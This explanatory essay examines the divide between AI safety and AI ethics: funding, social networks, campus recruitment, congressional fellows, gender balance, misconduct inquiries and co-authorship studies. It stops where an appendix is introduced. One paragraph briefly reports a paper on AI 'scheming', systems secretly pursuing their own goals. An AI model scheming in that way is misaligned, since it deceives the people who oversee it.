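Donors have had a much clearer effect on which subjects researchers work on. Gebru's main charge in 2022 was that research priorities follow funding, and Coefficient Giving, AI safety's largest funder, has since supplied good evidence for it. The funder says its staff see helping to create organisations they think should exist as part of their job. They also encourage grantees to propose bigger plans. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's programme for new AI safety organisations automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so even an excellent plan for reducing bias in lending would be rejected before a person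 read it.

Donors' preferences also leave gaps within AI safety. Coefficient Giving has said that some conservative groups that might do useful AI policy work may not suit Good Ventures. It also admitted that it was slow to increase its technical grants as AI improved, and was glad that a smaller fund had already started paying for such work. Many of its leading grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budgets. Coefficient Giving evidently sees dependence on one donor as a problem too, since it published these remarks in an article meant to recruit others.

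None of this shows that the chosen questions were bad. Funders who believe that AI could kill everyone will pay for research on preventing it, just as the Ford Foundation pays for research on inequality. The donors' main effect was to let more people act on that belief full time, and to attract others who might have worked on a different problem.

Funding also affected who could criticise AI safety's donors. Cremer and Kemp worried about how their field's funders would react, and several people who agreed with them kept quiet. Ford, MacArthur and others funded Gebru's institute, so she could attack Moskovitz in *Wired* without endangering its budget. Criticism of the donors may have come so often from AI ethics, and been so hostile, partly because people with milder objections and more inside knowledge had more to lose.

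## Studies of AI safety's social and professional networks

In AI safety, the people who give grants, do research and build advanced AI are often friends, partners or former colleagues. An academic study, an article in the online publication Transformer and two newspaper investigations document these ties well. None of them tested whether the ties made AI ethics researchers hostile, so that part of the explanation is an inference.

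### The Ahmed study

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, kept meeting effective altruists at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. They were a tight-knit group on the edge of the field. She told Hendrix that when Sam Bankman-Fried set up his own philanthropy in 2022, she wanted to know what the money would do for a group that already had members in influential places. She wrote *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* with four colleagues at Princeton, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. It appeared in April 2024 in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, which also contained Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL.

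Ahmed and her colleagues treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and ask how its members sustain it. On the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explained that they started with the grants of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to find out who belonged. They analysed four practices: careers advice and online forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

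Their main finding is that these practices both recruit people and produce knowledge. A student might begin with 80,000 Hours, which recommended AI safety as important, tractable and neglected, and lists jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The student reads the same few books as others in the community, then posts research on a forum, where others quickly build on it without peer review. Forecasts quantify the danger, and prizes, such as the $100,000 in workshop awards that Gebru noticed in 2022, give outsiders a reason to work on it. Members then take the community's ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

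Many people joined without accepting all of those ideas. Ahmed met people in effective altruist clothing who told her they disagreed with parts of the philosophy but liked the community. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to take a semester off from teaching and never asked what the fund hoped to achieve. When she later interviewed alignment researchers, she found most of them "very earnest", and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. This counts against the theory that AI safety's donors and researchers share one ideology, since a person can belong to the network for the community or the money.

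Ahmed also found little openness about those connections. When she first presented the research, a philosopher asked whether AI safety had disclosure rules like those for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed thought the practice was closer to the opposite, because she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out a project's link to effective altruism.

The study has influenced people who want to reform the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct, draws on it to argue that AI safety relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture, where everyone thinks alike. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders could check their claims. Ahmed herself used the phrase "epistemic monoculture" in the title of a talk (Science & Justice Research Center, *Shazeda Ahmed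 on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself*, 2025).

"Monoculture" implies a comparison that the study did not make. It excluded AI ethics by design, so it can show that AI safety is close-knit but not that it is more so than AI ethics or any other young field. The team also started from one effective altruist's grants, which made them likely to find other effective altruists. Ahmed was hardly neutral, though she doesn't describe her own work as AI ethics. She had worked at the AI Now Institute, and her mentor at the University of California, Los Angeles, Safiya Noble, had signed an open letter with Gebru. On *Overthink*, Ahmed called AI safety's success "hype". The contributors to the special issue reviewed one another's papers, a process similar to the one the study described in AI safety, where like-minded people judge each other's research.

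### Friends and partners across funders, nonprofits and labs

Celia Ford's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* appeared in Transformer soon after the publication's main funder, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving. The article discloses this funding, which gave Ford some reason to be gentle with the field. That makes her criticisms more credible and her reassurances a little less so.

Ford's best example is METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies that build such models, and it hired others from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When Ford wrote, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior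 AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

Leaders of Open Philanthropy and Anthropic also had close ties. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reported that Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and promised to put any returns into philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesman said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

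Those answers address money but not friendship. Ford's sources told her that people generally handle these conflicts in good faith, and she names no evaluation or grant that a relationship corrupted. Still, it is hard to publish a damning report on a company where one's friends work. Cremer and Kemp lost friends over their criticism, which is easier to understand in a field where so much of people's social life depends on their work.

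### Publishing outside peer review

Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Ford thinks the discussion on both sites is often quicker and more detailed than in academic journals. But the participants mostly know one another's assumptions already.

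David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety, once asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Ford reports that researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. They complain that these newcomers don't engage seriously with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and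 the grantmakers around them. Because he works in AI safety himself, his criticism is harder to dismiss as an outsider's resentment.

People in a close circle can also make the same mistakes. Ford quotes a paper on "scheming", meaning AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals. The paper warns that a small group of overlapping authors, who already expect dangerous AI, may read too much into what a model does. It compares them with the researchers who tried to teach apes language about 50 years ago and overinterpreted the animals' signs. The paper takes scheming seriously and therefore calls for stricter experiments.

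### The defence of a close-knit field

AI safety researchers spent close to a decade working almost alone, so the few people who shared their unusual worry got to know one another. Krueger told Ford that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Some of the isolation that critics object to therefore began as a response to rejection, and it then gave academics another reason to stay away.

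Close ties also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Ford that he had to vet strangers but could just message people he knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". This is a good argument against waiting for reviewers if one expects dangerous AI within a few years, but it doesn't justify ignoring what linguists and computer scientists have already published, since reading it takes only an afternoon.

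Some commenters on the Transformer article disagreed with it. One thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, since recruiters now look beyond the old circles and even advertise on LinkedIn. Another wanted more nuance, pointing out that most scholars in MATS, a leading training programme, publish at a main conference and that the UK's AI Security Institute has courted traditional academics. Someone doubted that universities would look less insular in a fair comparison, and someone else argued that every fast-moving field is a bubble and that outside interference would stop its progress.

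There is some evidence that AI safety's circle has widened. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. A 2026 conference paper by sociologists, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, maps who publishes with whom and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* argues that the community's spread across computer science, law and other disciplines protects it from the charge of insularity. But that argument depends on counting people who never called themselves members. Ahmed thinks the field is less interdisciplinary than it looks and borrows selectively from philosophy and geopolitics.

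### Student recruitment

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku reported on AI safety's campus groups for the Washington Post, in a story the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*. Within about a year and a half, groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT and Columbia. Open Philanthropy paid many of their leaders through a fellowship worth up to $80,000 a year, plus health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses. The groups taught students machine learning and helped them find jobs at AI start-ups and safety nonprofits.

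Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's group, described his plan in a blog post, including a pipeline for the most promising recruits. To protect the group's reputation, he wrote, "we’ll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". The phrase is partly a joke, since "unaligned" is the field's term for AI systems with the wrong goals, but it describes a real policy of keeping away from academics who might object. Mukobi's email inviting students to a seminar on AI safety didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. This fits Ahmed's account of concealment, but the story is not independent of her account, because it quotes her and she says her team's research partly inspired it.

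Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told the Post that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that other people were neglecting the more speculative risks. He also said both problems come from AI systems not doing what their programmers intended. Many AI ethics researchers would reject the second claim, because a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm people. A student society that leaves its philosophy out of an invitation to free bubble tea is guilty of minor secrecy at most. The pay is more unusual, since few undergraduates can earn $80,000 a year for running a club.

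Student interest in effective altruism has outlasted the scandals of 2022 and 2023. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), in 34th Street Magazine, reports that University of Pennsylvania students have revived an effective altruism club and that some of them are determined to save humanity from AI.

### Policy fellows in Washington

Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, government departments and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators who led on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies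 to need a licence for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would lock in the advantage of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected to the secrecy, saying, "It's all kind of hidden."

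Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't select applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In a 2022 document that partly contradicts him, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot called Horizon independent of Open Philanthropy but didn't say how much of its money still came from there. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

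The claim that the network was working for AI companies is weaker. Many experts disputed Levine's argument that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. But the companies themselves disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed the idea because it looked "like picking winners". Clark's opposition makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy was promoting licensing on behalf of its friends at Anthropic.

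The most suspicious episode involved Jeff Alstott, an effective altruist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had just received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI risk. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to people at the Omidyar Network, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the proposal wasn't final and that funders cannot influence its conclusions. The Omidyar Network itself funded AI ethics, so Alstott was evidently not hiding the plan from the AI ethics community.

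Fortune (2023) retold the story more harshly, describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence" across Washington, although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's public website. Funding congressional fellows was also common, and organisations such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science do it too. Several of the offices told Bordelon that their fellows worked under supervision or had little to do with AI policy. Both sides agreed that Congress had too few technical experts of its own. That shortage made Horizon's fellows useful and gave whoever paid them more influence.

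### How such ties could produce hostility

Researchers whose work goes unread and uncited have an obvious reason for resentment. But the recorded complaints about rediscovered methods come from specialists in language processing, so it is an inference that AI ethics researchers felt the same. The best-known quarrel over a citation suggests otherwise. Gebru and her co-authors were angry about what the 2023 pause letter cited their paper to support.

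Publicly documented marriages within AI safety make conflicts of interest look likely, but nobody has shown that any of these relationships changed a research finding. Critics can be hostile without such proof, however. Gebru and Mitchell had already seen Google put its own interests ahead of its researchers' work, and people with that experience would tend to assume the worst about a safety nonprofit whose staff came from AI companies.

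The evidence that policy access caused resentment is stronger, because critics said so. Venkatasubramanian believed that Congress would pay attention to AI only once: "if you only have one shot, what do you do?" A year earlier he had helped write the government's main statement on AI and civil rights, and now he saw another group's fellows in the offices that would write the laws. Raji called effective altruists "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology", and thought civil rights groups were outmatched. It is still an inference that the fellows changed any bill, or that these critics would have been friendlier without them. Venkatasubramanian also called the risk "speculative science fiction", an objection unrelated to who pays for congressional staff. Horizon's fellowships began in 2022, so they may have sharpened the later attacks but cannot explain those of 2016.

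People who also dislike AI ethics have attacked the same network, so its organised, well-funded influence evidently annoys rivals with very different politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that former White House AI adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI.

If the social explanation is right, critics who know AI safety people personally should also be less hostile. Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar who studied nuclear war and climate change, is an example. He helped teach a class on human extinction with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine. Luby came to find the arguments about AI persuasive, but Edwards did not. When the Post asked him whether AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", and he complained that the online forums cut out the academic world. Yet he thought there should be room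 to think about AI safety, and he called the forum posts "really readable". Working with Luby may have kept the disagreement friendly, but the more than $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had given the two of them may have done so too.

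## Gender balance and reports of sexual misconduct

More than two thirds of effective altruists are men, and the share is higher among rationalists and technical AI safety researchers, so critics who complain that AI safety's membership is narrow have the basic facts right. In early 2023, press investigations also accused these circles of tolerating sexual misconduct, a more serious charge. Later inquiries found misconduct in two cases and criticised how effective altruist organisations had handled them. The complaints about membership began years before the scandals, so the scandals can only have reinforced them.

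### What the surveys show

The best source on effective altruism's membership is the EA Survey, which 2,078 people answered in 2024. Among respondents who gave their gender, 68.8% were men and 26.3% were women. Three quarters of all respondents were white and about a tenth were Asian. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. About politics, 70% leaned left and 4.5% leaned right.

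| Survey | Respondents | Women | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey 2017 | 1,160 | 26.1% | 88.5% |
| EA Survey 2020 | 1,621 | 26.5% | 81.5% |
| EA Survey 2022 | 3,245 | 29.3% | 78.0% |
| EA Survey 2024 | 1,916 | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| LessWrong 2022 | 186 | 11.5% | 82.7% |

The EA rows count people who answered the question about gender. Effective altruism has become steadily less white, but its gender balance has hardly changed since 2017.

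Many effective altruists don't work on AI, and those who do research of any kind are disproportionately men. In 2024, 20.2% of the men and 14% of the women gave research as their main career strategy, which works out to almost four men for every woman in that group. The imbalance seems to be greater in alignment research. AE Studio, an alignment company, surveyed about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers and found about nine men for every woman among the alignment researchers.

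The figures for rationalists are less reliable. *2022 Survey Results* reported that 11.5% of LessWrong respondents were female, which is only about 21 people. Participation has also varied widely, from 3,083 people in 2016 to 61 in 2020, and *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) counted 558. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) still described the demographic data as the best view of who is in the community. *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew 5,975 responses from readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, so the LessWrong survey probably reaches a small part of the wider circle.

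All these surveys are voluntary, and nobody knows the true make-up of either movement. The EA Survey's analysts suspect that it underrepresents people who are less involved in the movement. Response rates can also differ by gender. Greif, in *State of JS 2024 Outreach and Diversity Report*, says that women are a minority of web developers and make up an even smaller share of respondents to a well-known survey of the field. If women are also underrepresented in surveys of LessWrong, its users include more women than the figures suggest, though hardly enough to make it balanced.

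Women earn roughly a fifth of computer science degrees in the United States. Effective altruism as a whole is a little less male than that, while LessWrong and alignment research look more male. AI safety inherited part of its imbalance from computer science, which trains many of its researchers, and seems to have added some of its own. AI ethics also draws partly on computer science, but its best-known critics of AI safety, including Crawford, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Hanna, are mostly women. They are too few to establish the gender balance of AI ethics as a whole, but their prominence means that the public dispute has often been between women on one side and men on the other.

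### The TIME and Bloomberg investigations

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan discovered effective altruism as a student in India and joined its gatherings after she moved to San Francisco. In November 2022 she wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of its funding and opportunities. She took the post down after one commenter called it "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment".

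TIME published her account with those of six other women in February 2023, after interviewing more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. The women alleged conduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area but also in three other states and abroad. Many of the women spoke anonymously because a few people controlled the best jobs. TIME checked the accounts against documents from the period and with people the women had told soon afterwards. These checks make it unlikely that the women invented their stories later, but they can't establish what happened in private.

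Several accounts concern men with influence over younger women's careers. Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal gatherings had pressed her three times in one year to join polyamorous relationships and shamed her for refusing. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, said that when she was a 22-year-old student, a prominent man in AI nearly twice her age told her that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. Several women thought polyamory made such approaches easier to excuse. There were no reliable figures on how common polyamory was, though a former data scientist in the movement guessed about 30%. Many people, including many women, had entered these relationships willingly.

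TIME's most detailed example was a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. The house had no formal connection with the movement but often hosted its events. In late 2021, a former girlfriend of a man who helped run the house accused him of sexual misconduct. The woman who ran it with him said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both accusations and said his co-leader was using them to gain control of the house. Both women went to the police, who confirmed to TIME only that the reports existed.

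The residents discussed the accusations in a shared document. One estimated that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, and concluded that the chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible" was between 27% and 96%. The arithmetic is correct for a household of about 31 people who are all equally likely to be guilty, but it leaves out the accusations. The residents needed to judge whether this man had done what two women said he had. The household brought in a mediator, who told TIME that she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise people. Both women remembered her dwelling on the man's career. She denied defending him. He eventually stepped down as co-leader.

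Bloomberg's investigation, published on 7 March 2023, focused on the rationalists. A woman told the reporter that one man in the community had introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait", meaning bait for rationalists. She had heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, but when she asked about them, her peers dismissed them as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later accused an AI researcher she had dated of sexual misconduct and reported him to the San Francisco police.

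This is the closest connection in either investigation between misconduct and belief in AI risk. If people think a few researchers may save the world, they have a reason to overlook how those researchers behave. But other industries also excuse misconduct by people they value, without believing that the world is at stake. Astrix (2026), in *Reflecting On a Few Very, Very Strange Years*, recalls Susan Rigetti's 2017 essay about Uber, where managers cited a man's status as a "High Performer" when they refused to discipline him for harassing her.

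### The inquiry into Owen Cotton-Barratt

One of TIME's anonymous accounts led to a formal finding. A woman said that an influential effective altruist had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, and that she was surprised to find she would be staying at his home. She also said he had spoken to her about masturbating before seeing her. Owen Cotton-Barratt then said publicly that he was the man. He sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, part of the group that ran the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and was helping to organise a summit on existential risk. The rest of the board, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced that he had resigned on 11 February 2023 and that they were hiring outside lawyers to investigate.

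Cotton-Barratt admitted significant mistakes. He said that he and the woman had been friends who spoke unusually openly, and that he had no part in the employer's decision. But he acknowledged that he had failed to see how much power he had over her. He also said that on four other occasions he had expressed attraction to someone in a way he now regretted.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills carried out the investigation, and Effective Ventures (EV) published its boards' conclusions in early 2024. The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, sometimes after a warning. In at least one case, he had kept trying to contact a woman after she asked him to stop. The boards called this sexual misconduct and said it had caused substantial harm. They banned him from EV's activities for the two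 years following his resignation. He replied that the findings gave a broadly accurate impression, though the one about continued contact confused him.

The boards also criticised the CEA's community health team, which deals with complaints. Julia Wise, its longest-serving member, had known about the job interview since 2021. She was friends with Cotton-Barratt and told the woman so, but they went ahead because neither could think of a better option. The woman told Wise it was unhealthy that powerful people in the movement were so entangled. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues but did not tell the full board until TIME's article appeared. She apologised, saying she should have asked for help and taken the pattern of his behaviour more seriously.

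EV's boards found that the team had made important but unintentional mistakes, and decided against disciplinary action. They required written rules on conflicts of interest and on when to report a case to the board. The team also began having several caseworkers review difficult cases together. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the investigators' full report, so outsiders have to trust the summary. It is fairly credible, since the boards published conclusions that embarrassed a former colleague and their own staff.

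### A second case at the Centre for Effective Altruism

These reforms did not prevent another failure. Fran (2026), in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, describes what happened after she was raped in 2024, in an attack unrelated to her work at the CEA. That November, a colleague wrote a long document that included a sexualised account of the rape and speculation about her mental health, and sent it to the chief executive, the human resources department and others. At least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 received it. Fran says nobody acted to protect her for about nine months, and that she knew of the document only because one recipient told her unofficially.

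After Fran complained, an outside lawyer concluded in October 2025 that the document was harassment. The CEA proposed a no-contact order, and its staff suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes for the two colleagues, who worked in the same office. Fran resigned and appealed. A second outside investigator found that the document amounted to sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that the CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and chosen to ignore it. The colleague then left, and the CEA paid Fran a settlement without asking her to keep quiet. Its chief executive publicly apologised and admitted serious mistakes, including his own.

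Unlike the Cotton-Barratt case, in which one person had kept too much to herself, Fran's case involved many people who had the information and did not act, so rules about whom to inform would not have helped. The community health team had tried to step in, but as Fran understands it, the CEA told the team to leave the matter to human resources. She argues that the written policy was never the problem.

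Fran now works for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In October 2026, writing as Frances Lorenz, she and two other women began to collect reports of harassment and discrimination, mainly in AI safety. Lorenz (2026) says in *Discrimination in AI safety* that they will use the reports to ask Coefficient Giving and other funders to set minimum standards for the groups they support. One of the three, Sarah Gokhale, manages events at Coefficient Giving. She says that she left the CEA because it had handled Fran's case so badly, and that she witnesses harassment and discrimination in AI safety every week. The field's dependence on a few donors can make people afraid to complain, but the women's plan relies on it, because those donors could impose rules on much of the field.

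### Is the problem worse than elsewhere?

Wise told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She doubted that anyone could tell whether this was a problem with effective altruism, the Bay Area or society in general. The complaints can't be used to calculate a rate of harassment comparable with other workplaces. Twenty complaints would be about one for every 300 of the more than 6,000 people who attended the movement's main conferences in 2022, but many members never attend a conference, and many people who experience harassment never report it.

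One effective altruist argued on the EA Forum that the comparison still matters, because newcomers should be especially wary if harassment is more common in the movement than elsewhere, and special suspicion is unfair if it is less common. Other members found it demoralising that people answered accounts of harm by asking for statistics. The women quoted in TIME thought that effective altruism had particular dangers, because its members work, live and sleep together and a mission to save humanity lets people excuse bad behaviour.

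The women's explanation is plausible, but nobody has the figures to show that the movement is worse than the rest of Silicon Valley. One of TIME's sources later blamed conditions across the region's AI and start-up scene, such as investors' personal connections, parties in shared houses, and the power of wealthy researchers over young women looking for work. Both outside inquiries found failures in handling complaints, and these are failures whether or not harassment is more common in effective altruism than elsewhere.

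### Complaints about membership before 2023

Crawford wrote about "affluent white men" in 2016, almost seven years before TIME's article, and Gebru described effective altruists as overwhelmingly white and male in November 2022, two months before it. Neither needed inside information, because the movement had been publishing figures on its gender and racial makeup since its first survey in 2014. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reported that 71% of 2,513 respondents were male and 87% were white.

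Some critics may have heard about misconduct before the press did, since several of the incidents took place in 2018 or earlier and the Bay Area's AI research community is small. But the published criticism from those years is about who belonged to AI safety and what they overlooked, not how they treated women.

AI ethics researchers also made surprisingly little use of the reports. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter came out two weeks after Bloomberg's story. Gebru and her co-authors, who had reason to discredit the letter, attacked its ideas rather than citing the reports. In their 2026 podcast, Bender and Hanna objected to an all-male panel but focused on evidence.

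Other critics base their arguments on the movement's behaviour. Torres calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult", and several of the women in TIME had also described its atmosphere as cult-like. The blogger Gyges (2026) goes further in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, dismissing everyone outside the rationalist core as a smokescreen and arguing that such people should not make policy.

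### Does misconduct discredit the warnings about AI?

Misconduct by people who fear AI is not evidence that AI is safe, because whether a system could escape human control depends on the system. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the same worry from outside these circles. If everyone else were a smokescreen, as Gyges claims, no outsider's agreement could count as evidence.

Conduct matters when outsiders have to rely on someone's judgment. In a forum discussion, an effective altruist argued that work on the far future gets little feedback from events, so it depends on a few experts who can see past their own interests. Cotton-Barratt's behaviour had lowered this person's confidence that he could. The same reasoning applies to AI safety groups, which ask the public to trust them to examine companies where their friends work. Wise tried to be fair to a woman who was complaining about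 Wise's friend, but by Wise's own account did not do enough. That is a good reason to want independent checks on AI safety's evaluators, whatever one thinks of their theory about AI.

### Does a narrow membership overlook some harms?

Crawford's argument that privileged people overlook the harms of biased software is more relevant to the rift, because it would explain why AI safety researchers chose the problems they did. The simplest version is that people care about dangers to themselves. Effective altruists fit that version poorly, because they are used to caring about beings very unlike themselves. Their movement began with giving to people in extreme poverty, and 46% of respondents to its 2024 survey were vegan or vegetarian, many times the share in the general population.

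A better version of the argument is that people fail to notice harms that neither they nor their friends experience. Managers at the Centre for Effective Altruism were used to very candid conversations with their staff, and several of them read a colleague's account of a woman's rape without recognising it as harassment. If they could miss harm to someone in their own office, AI safety researchers could easily miss the harm a biased hiring program does to strangers. But women were among those who failed to act in both cases that led to formal findings, so recruiting more women would not have been enough by itself.

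There is also a simpler explanation than membership, which is that people who expect extinction rank every other harm below it, whatever their sex or skin colour. Crawford's explanation is only a reasonable suspicion until someone checks whether AI safety groups with the same beliefs and donors but a more mixed membership give more attention to bias and surveillance.

### Did misconduct drive women out?

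Joseph moved away from effective altruism partly because of how it treated women. Fran resigned from the CEA, and Gokhale left after her. The two lost confidence in their employer but not in the cause. Both still work for organisations in or around AI safety, and Fran says she still likes effective altruism.

The surveys can't show how many others left for good. Women's share of EA Survey respondents fell from 29.3% in 2022 to 26.3% in 2024, across the period of the scandals. But it had been 26.1% in 2017 and 26.5% in 2020, and the number of people who answered the gender question fell by 41% between the last two surveys, so a change in who took part could explain the drop. More suggestively, women make up a larger share of people who joined recently than of those who joined long ago. Either the movement has become better at recruiting women, or women leave sooner than men. The survey's analysts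 say their data fit both explanations. People who left could best help distinguish between the two, but a survey of current members doesn't reach them.

None of AI safety's leading critics was a woman who had left it and taken her grievances to AI ethics, which is one way the departures could have contributed to the rift. Gebru, Mitchell and Bender were never members of AI safety, and Gebru and Mitchell accused Google, their employer, of mistreating them. Torres left the movement over its ideas and became one of its fiercest opponents. The women's departures more likely did harm inside AI safety, by removing people who might have spoken up for the concerns that AI ethics researchers accused it of ignoring.

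## What publication records show about the divide

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together, and most of their papers don't discuss the other field. Two studies have measured this separation, which is smaller than the best-known figure suggests. Fewer than 1% of the papers contain open attacks.

### Who writes with whom

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller released the first large study of co-authorship across AI safety and AI ethics. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, nine on machine learning or language processing and three on AI's ethics or security. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "disparate impact" for ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

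A paper counted as pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers together. The co-author network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

In the co-authorship network of AI safety and AI ethics researchers, 83.1% of links joined two people in the same group. This share is called homophily.

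The percentages that Roytburg and Miller give for each field imply that, of every 100 co-authorship links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. About 83% of links therefore stayed within a field. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, roughly half of the links would still have done so, and the 83% should be judged against that baseline.

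Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship steps between researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, and a co-author's co-author is two steps away. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the figure was 21.5%.

### Doubts about the 83.1%

In the network, 51.0% of authors had mixed labels. By the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would need to have only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. Every link between the fields must therefore involve a mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. They don't explain how they chose the side, and a different rule could change the result.

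The labels also come from the same papers that create the links. When two people write a paper on reward hacking together, it moves both their labels toward safety, which builds some homophily into the method. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the random networks but not from the real one, so the real network would look more divided than chance even if researchers ignored camp when choosing collaborators.

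Roytburg and Miller argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of this concentration comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, as in most sciences, rather than from the divide.

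After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, paths between the two fields still existed, and 81.8% of them ran through the top 5%. The share that ran through the top 1%, about 46 people, fell to zero, as it did in the randomised networks. A commentator, bradleclerc, misread this result in *Closing the Gap*, writing that removing the top 1% leaves the two communities "completely disconnected".

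The most revealing figures are in the appendix, which shows how many pairs of authors were within a given number of steps.

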